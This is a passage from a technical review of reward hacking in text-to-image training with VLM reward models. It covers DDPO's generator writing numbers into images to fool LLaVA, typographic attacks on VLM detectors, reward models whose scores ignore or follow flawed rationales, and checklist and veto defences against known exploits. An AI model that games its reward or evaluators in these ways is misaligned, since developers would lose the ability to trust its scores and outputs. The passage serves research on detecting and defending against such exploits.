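Let e(x) be the encoding of an image x. The VLM works from e(x) and never from x itself, so for a given prompt the average reward is

r(x) = Σ P(z | e(x)) · s(e(x), z)

where z is a rationale and s is the score that goes with it. If a normal hand and a malformed one have the same encoding, every term in the sum is the same for both images, and so is the reward. A longer rationale doesn't help, because the VLM would write it from the same numbers. Reasoning can only help with details that survive in the encoding and that the VLM would miss if it had to answer at once.

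Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRM* that most VLMs lose such details because their vision encoders were trained, like CLIP, to match images with text. A caption usually describes what a picture contains and rarely mentions how well it is composed or whether its objects are coherent, so the encoders capture content well but miss much of the structure and fine detail.

Their remedy is to build the reward model from a diffusion model, on the theory that a network able to generate detailed images must represent those details. They took Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, removed its last three layers to bring it to about 2 billion parameters, and added a small network that outputs a score. They then trained it on 1.4 million preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives its preference accuracy on four test sets, next to two sizes of the VLM-based HPSv3:

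| Reward model | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, 2B | 57.9% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| DRM, 2B | 64.1% | 73.4% | 82.2% | 74.0% |
| HPSv3, 7B | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

At equal size, the diffusion backbone scores 1.4 to 9.8 points higher than the VLM on all four sets. The comparison is fairly well matched, since Zhang and colleagues followed HPSv3's method of assembling training data. But the 7-billion-parameter VLM scores higher than the diffusion backbone on three of the four sets, so a larger VLM can make up for much of whatever its encoder loses.

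Preference accuracy is also only indirect evidence about the detail an encoder loses, because people may prefer an image for its content, which a CLIP-style encoder captures well. Pairs of clean and damaged images are a more direct test. On such pairs, ArtifactReward, an ordinary VLM with a good prompt, picked the clean image 80% of the time. A diffusion backbone could also miss some defects. If a generator often draws malformed hands, its internal features may not separate them well from normal ones.

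DRM writes no text, so it can't replace a reasoning reward model directly. A developer could add diffusion features to a VLM's input. Li and colleagues similarly added frame differences to make their reward model sensitive to lost motion. A simpler step is to give the reward model larger images. When Zhang and colleagues trained DRM on 512-pixel images instead of 256-pixel ones, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.1 points.

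### Writing inside the picture

One of the earliest cases of a generator hacking a VLM involved text. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Black, Janner and colleagues, introduced DDPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion models that preceded Flow-GRPO. One of the paper's rewards was the similarity in meaning between the prompt and a short description of the image written by LLaVA, an open VLM.

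On prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA's description was based on the text, and the reward rose.

The set-up resembles a reasoning reward model in that the VLM first describes the image and the reward then depends on that description. The description was the weak point here, because a false statement in it directly raised the reward. The resemblance is limited because LLaVA, a 2023 model, had no training on image preferences and described the image without assessing it.

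The same experiments may have produced a subtler exploit. When the prompts asked for animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, nearly all the images drifted toward a cartoon style, which the reward didn't specify. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes may be more common as illustrations in the generator's pre-training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the generator was learning to make pictures that are easy for a VLM to read.

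They knew of no general remedy, and chose by hand the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated.

More recent VLMs have the same weakness. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) put misleading text into images and had VLMs judge whether each image was real or AI-generated (*Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*). The VLMs were generally easier to mislead in reasoning modes than when answering directly. Larger models tended to be more accurate on clean images but easier to mislead with text.

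This task differs from scoring quality, and Lee and colleagues inserted the text deliberately, so the result doesn't show that a generator would discover the trick during training, though DDPO shows that one can. Together, the two results count against the idea that more reasoning and a bigger VLM always make a reward safer. A plausible explanation is that larger VLMs read better, and that quoting the text in a rationale lets the text affect the score again.

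For counting prompts, an object detector avoids the problem because it doesn't process written text. For prompts that request no text, a developer could blank out any lettering and score the image again. A large drop would suggest that the lettering had raised the score, although the score could also drop because blanking hid part of the subject.

### When the score ignores the rationale

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that, in a minority of cases, the score from Z-Reward's teacher depends only weakly on the reasoning before it. They attribute this to the losses that train the score directly on human labels. One of these losses is the average of −log q(h) over the rationales, where q(h) is the probability the teacher gives to the human score h. The target h is the same after every rationale, good or bad.

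Suppose people gave an image a 2 because of a sixth finger, and one rationale mentions the finger while another says the hand looks good. If the score depends on the rationale, the teacher might give the 2 a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second, for an average loss of 1.20. If the score doesn't depend on the rationale and the teacher gives the 2 a probability of 0.6 both times, the loss is only 0.51. Minimizing this loss therefore encourages the teacher to ignore rationales when they are unreliable. The GRPO part of the training counteracts this by making the mistaken rationale less likely, but it can't remove every mistake.

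When the score depends only weakly on the rationale, requiring a rationale does not protect against reward hacking. The model has learned to predict the score directly from the image, as a scalar model does, and can rely on the same shortcuts. The rationale may even correctly describe a fault that doesn't lower the score.

Besides consistency checks, Jin and colleagues suggest contrastive supervision, which could mean training the score to change when the rationale does. In a survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues similarly report that generative reward models for language models can give correct scores for unsound reasons when trained only on the final verdict, so some newer methods also supervise the rationale. Gambashidze and colleagues' listener is a visual example, though it reduced contradictions only modestly.

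A developer can also check whether the reward model's scores match its rationales while a generator is training. A second model predicts each score from the rationale alone. If the reward model's scores increasingly exceed these predictions, the generator may be raising the reward through something the rationales don't mention. This check would not detect rationales that are wrong.

### When the score follows a bad rationale

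A tighter link between the rationale and the score helps only if the rationale is right. In the DeScore paper, Wang and colleagues compare their model with UnifiedReward-Think on example videos with camera movement and with moving subjects. They report that UnifiedReward-Think often fails when its reasoning is poor, because its score comes directly from that reasoning. Their evidence is a handful of examples chosen to show DeScore's advantages, and they don't count how often these failures happen.

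Li and colleagues' test on image-quality models is stronger evidence, because their 32-billion-parameter model often followed a rationale for the wrong image even though it did almost as well without one of its own. UnifiedReward-Think may be similar, since it lost little accuracy when it answered without reasoning first, yet a bad rationale can apparently still lower its score.

That combination is unfavourable for resisting reward hacking, because a generator only has to produce images that lead the VLM to a flattering description.

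DeScore's remedy is to hide some of the rationales in the first stage of training, which prepares the scoring head for a missing rationale. This doesn't prepare it for a misleading one, because DeScore had already filtered out rationales that disagreed with the human choice. The second stage comes closer to addressing misleading rationales, since the head then learns from rationales that the model writes itself, including wrong ones.

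Reward drift, in which the rationales change and the head doesn't adapt to them, lowered accuracy by 12 points on VideoGen-Bench but by only about one point on the older clips of GenAI-Bench. A generator might cause a similar mismatch late in training if its videos lead to rationales unlike those the head was trained on. Wang and colleagues did not measure DeScore's accuracy on such videos.

The weakness of the Z-Reward teacher is that its head can overrule the rationale even when the rationale is correct. A better training set would teach it when to rely on the rationale and when to overrule it. The set could pair rationales that contain one false statement, such as a mention of a sixth finger that isn't there, with the correct score for the image. The model would then lower the score for a fault in the rationale only if the image confirms it, to the extent that its encoder can detect such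 faults.

### Small judges

In *UniWorld-V2*, whose judges score without reasoning, edits strayed from the source image under a 3-billion-parameter judge, and a 7-billion-parameter judge eased the problem. A likely explanation is that a small VLM has trouble comparing two images and checking that everything outside the requested change has stayed the same. If it mainly checks the change, an edit that also alters the background gets nearly the same reward as a clean one, so the reward doesn't stop the drift. *UniWorld-V2* supports the hacking claim with example images and reward curves. Its ablation gives benchmark scores for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter judges but not for the smallest, so we can't tell how much quality the editor lost.

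The experiment can't show whether reasoning would have kept the 3-billion-parameter judge from being hacked. It would probably have helped only partly, because the smallest reasoning judge in Liu, Yu and colleagues' language-model study was still hacked, and a small model's weaker rationales can lead to wrong scores.

A developer who doesn't have the resources to run a large judge could train a smaller model to copy its scores, as the Z-Reward student does. But even a large judge doesn't always prevent reward hacking. The next case involved a reward model with 27 billion parameters.

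### Adding checks for known exploits

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues tried to block specific exploits while fine-tuning FLUX.2-dev, an open 32-billion-parameter generator, with DiffusionNFT. Most of them work at Arena, a company that ranks AI models by public vote.

The main reward comes from the Arena reward model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen VLM with a linear head that outputs a scalar score, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on about 5 million votes. Parallel runs used PickScore instead. Neither model writes any reasoning. To measure progress, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the trained generator's images with the original's on 1,000 prompts. After training on the Arena reward model alone, the generator won 50.7% of comparisons at its best checkpoint, and with PickScore it won 46.1%. In both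 runs, the generator became steadily worse at following prompts while the rewards kept rising, so using a large VLM trained on millions of votes did not prevent hacking.

The team then added a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt, covering what the prompt asks for. This helped a lot, but it also rewarded the generator for adding extra objects, which Ban and colleagues explain make the required concepts easier to recognise. For example, one prompt asked for toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator added a solid wooden horse to the table. The team therefore added a second checklist, used only for prompts that leave little room for invention, to check that the image contains nothing the prompt didn't request. With both checklists, the win rate rose to 64.2% with the Arena reward model and 58.1% with PickScore.

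They then examined 205 failures of the best generator from this stage and found two recurring exploits, adding garbled or unrequested text and turning requested illustration styles into cinematic photographs. They blame the scalar preference reward for both. This is plausible, but the generator had trained on the preference reward and the checklists together, and no experiment separates their effects. No part of the reward uses reasoning, and the VLM that answers the checklists is instructed not to explain its answers. The exploits are therefore not evidence that a generator can hack a reasoning reward model, or that reasoning would have prevented them.

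The same VLM performs the two new checks. For text, it judges whether the lettering in a single image is free of gibberish, misspellings and accidental repetition. For style, it compares the new image with one that the frozen original generator made from the same prompt and judges which is more photorealistic, because it is hard to say from a single image how much realism is too much. It sees each pair in both orders. The style check applies only if the prompt asks for a non-photographic style.

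A failed check works as a veto. Let z be the image's preference score after standardising, so that 0 is average, and let v be 1 if the image fails any applicable check and 0 otherwise. The preference part of the reward becomes

z − v · max(z, 0)

An image with z = 1.5 and garbled text drops to 0, while one with z = −0.5 stays at −0.5. Passing a check never adds to the reward, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the checks.

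### What the checks changed

The table shows win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev, according to two judges. A pair counts as half a win if the verdict changes when the images swap places.

| Version | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Arena reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena reward | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checklists, no exploit checks | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
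| Exploit checks as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Exploit checks on every prompt | 55.9% | 57.0% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| Exploit checks as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Merged model | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

The veto didn't raise the overall win rate. The first two rows differ by less than the margin of error in most columns, and the two versions tied at 56.3% on 791 prompts from another benchmark. But clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the checks and 3% without them, which suggests that the text check worked. The comparisons don't include the most direct measure, which is how often each exploit appeared before and after.

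How the checks enter the reward matters far more. Adding them as a separate reward lowered scores by 11 to 15 points with Gemini as the judge. Ban and colleagues chose the veto because an added reward gives the generator another target to exploit. Standardising the added reward may make this worse. Suppose passing a check scores 1, failing scores 0, and 10% of images fail. The mean is then 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.3, so after standardising, a failing image gets −3 and a passing image gets +0.33. The penalty for a misspelt shop sign would outweigh most differences in quality, and the generator's safest choice would be to leave out the sign.

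The merged model in the last row averages the weight changes from the first two runs. It did best in every column. The two runs seem to have different weaknesses, since the run without checks clearly lost on 204 prompts and the run with checks on 234, but only 92 of those prompts were the same. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run helped much less or not at all, so the benefit seems to come from combining different rewards.

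Public votes on Arena's leaderboard support the recipe as a whole. The original generator scored 1,133, the version with checklists alone 1,190 and the merged model 1,202. The margins of error for the last two overlap, and the team didn't enter the version with exploit checks separately, so the votes can't show what those checks contributed. All the training runs also used a single random seed.

The team repeated the first stage with another generator, Ideogram 4, and saw no clear exploits of this kind, so they added no checks. Training instead damaged the generator's ability to render text, so they had to add a reward for legible lettering. A list of exploits from one generator may therefore be of little use for the next.

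### Exploits that nobody has listed

An audit can miss an exploit simply because it is rare. If it accounts for a share f of failures, the chance that none of 205 random failures shows it is

(1 − f)^205

or about 13% for f = 1% and 36% for f = 0.5%.

The way the failures were selected is a bigger problem. The 205 failures appear to be the images that Gemini judged worse than the original generator's, since their number almost equals the 204 clear losses. If Gemini also prefers an image that exploits the reward model, that image counts as a win and nobody examines it. An audit should therefore include wins, and people should choose at least some of the cases. Auditors should also examine sets of images to catch drifts like the one toward White faces in Abdel Magid and colleagues' study.

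Each check also covers only part of the exploit it targets. The style check compares photorealism, so a generator that turns every watercolour into an oil painting would pass. The text check looks for garbled or repeated lettering, so a neatly written "six turtles" above eight turtles would pass. The checklists might still catch the false label, but only if the VLM counts the turtles instead of reading the label. The checklist of unwanted additions is also skipped when the classifier fails to recognise a strict prompt. In a test on 400 prompts, it missed 22 of the 122 that people considered strict.

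In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that safety filters built around past exploits can miss new ones, which they compare to undiscovered security flaws. They recommend training "hacker models" to search for exploits continually. For an image reward, this could mean training a generator without a drift penalty until it fails, then having people inspect the results before the real run begins. The search would still find only the exploits that generator can reach.

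Other defences don't need a list of known exploits. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as an adversarial attack, in which small changes to an input produce a large change in the output. It counters this by perturbing inputs and network weights during training, so that a high reward counts for less if it disappears after a slight change. This should work best against fragile pixel patterns. Large lettering or a photographic style would remain after a small perturbation, so this method complements the exploit checks.

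Developers can also keep retraining the reward model on the generator's latest images, as Mao and colleagues did with PickScore. According to the survey, the two models can settle on shared shortcuts if they adapt only to each other. The retraining therefore needs outside information, such as new human preferences. A reasoning reward model would also need new rationales, and a teacher that misses the exploit can't supply them. Short human comments on the latest images, like those VideoScore2's annotators wrote, would give the teacher the missing information.
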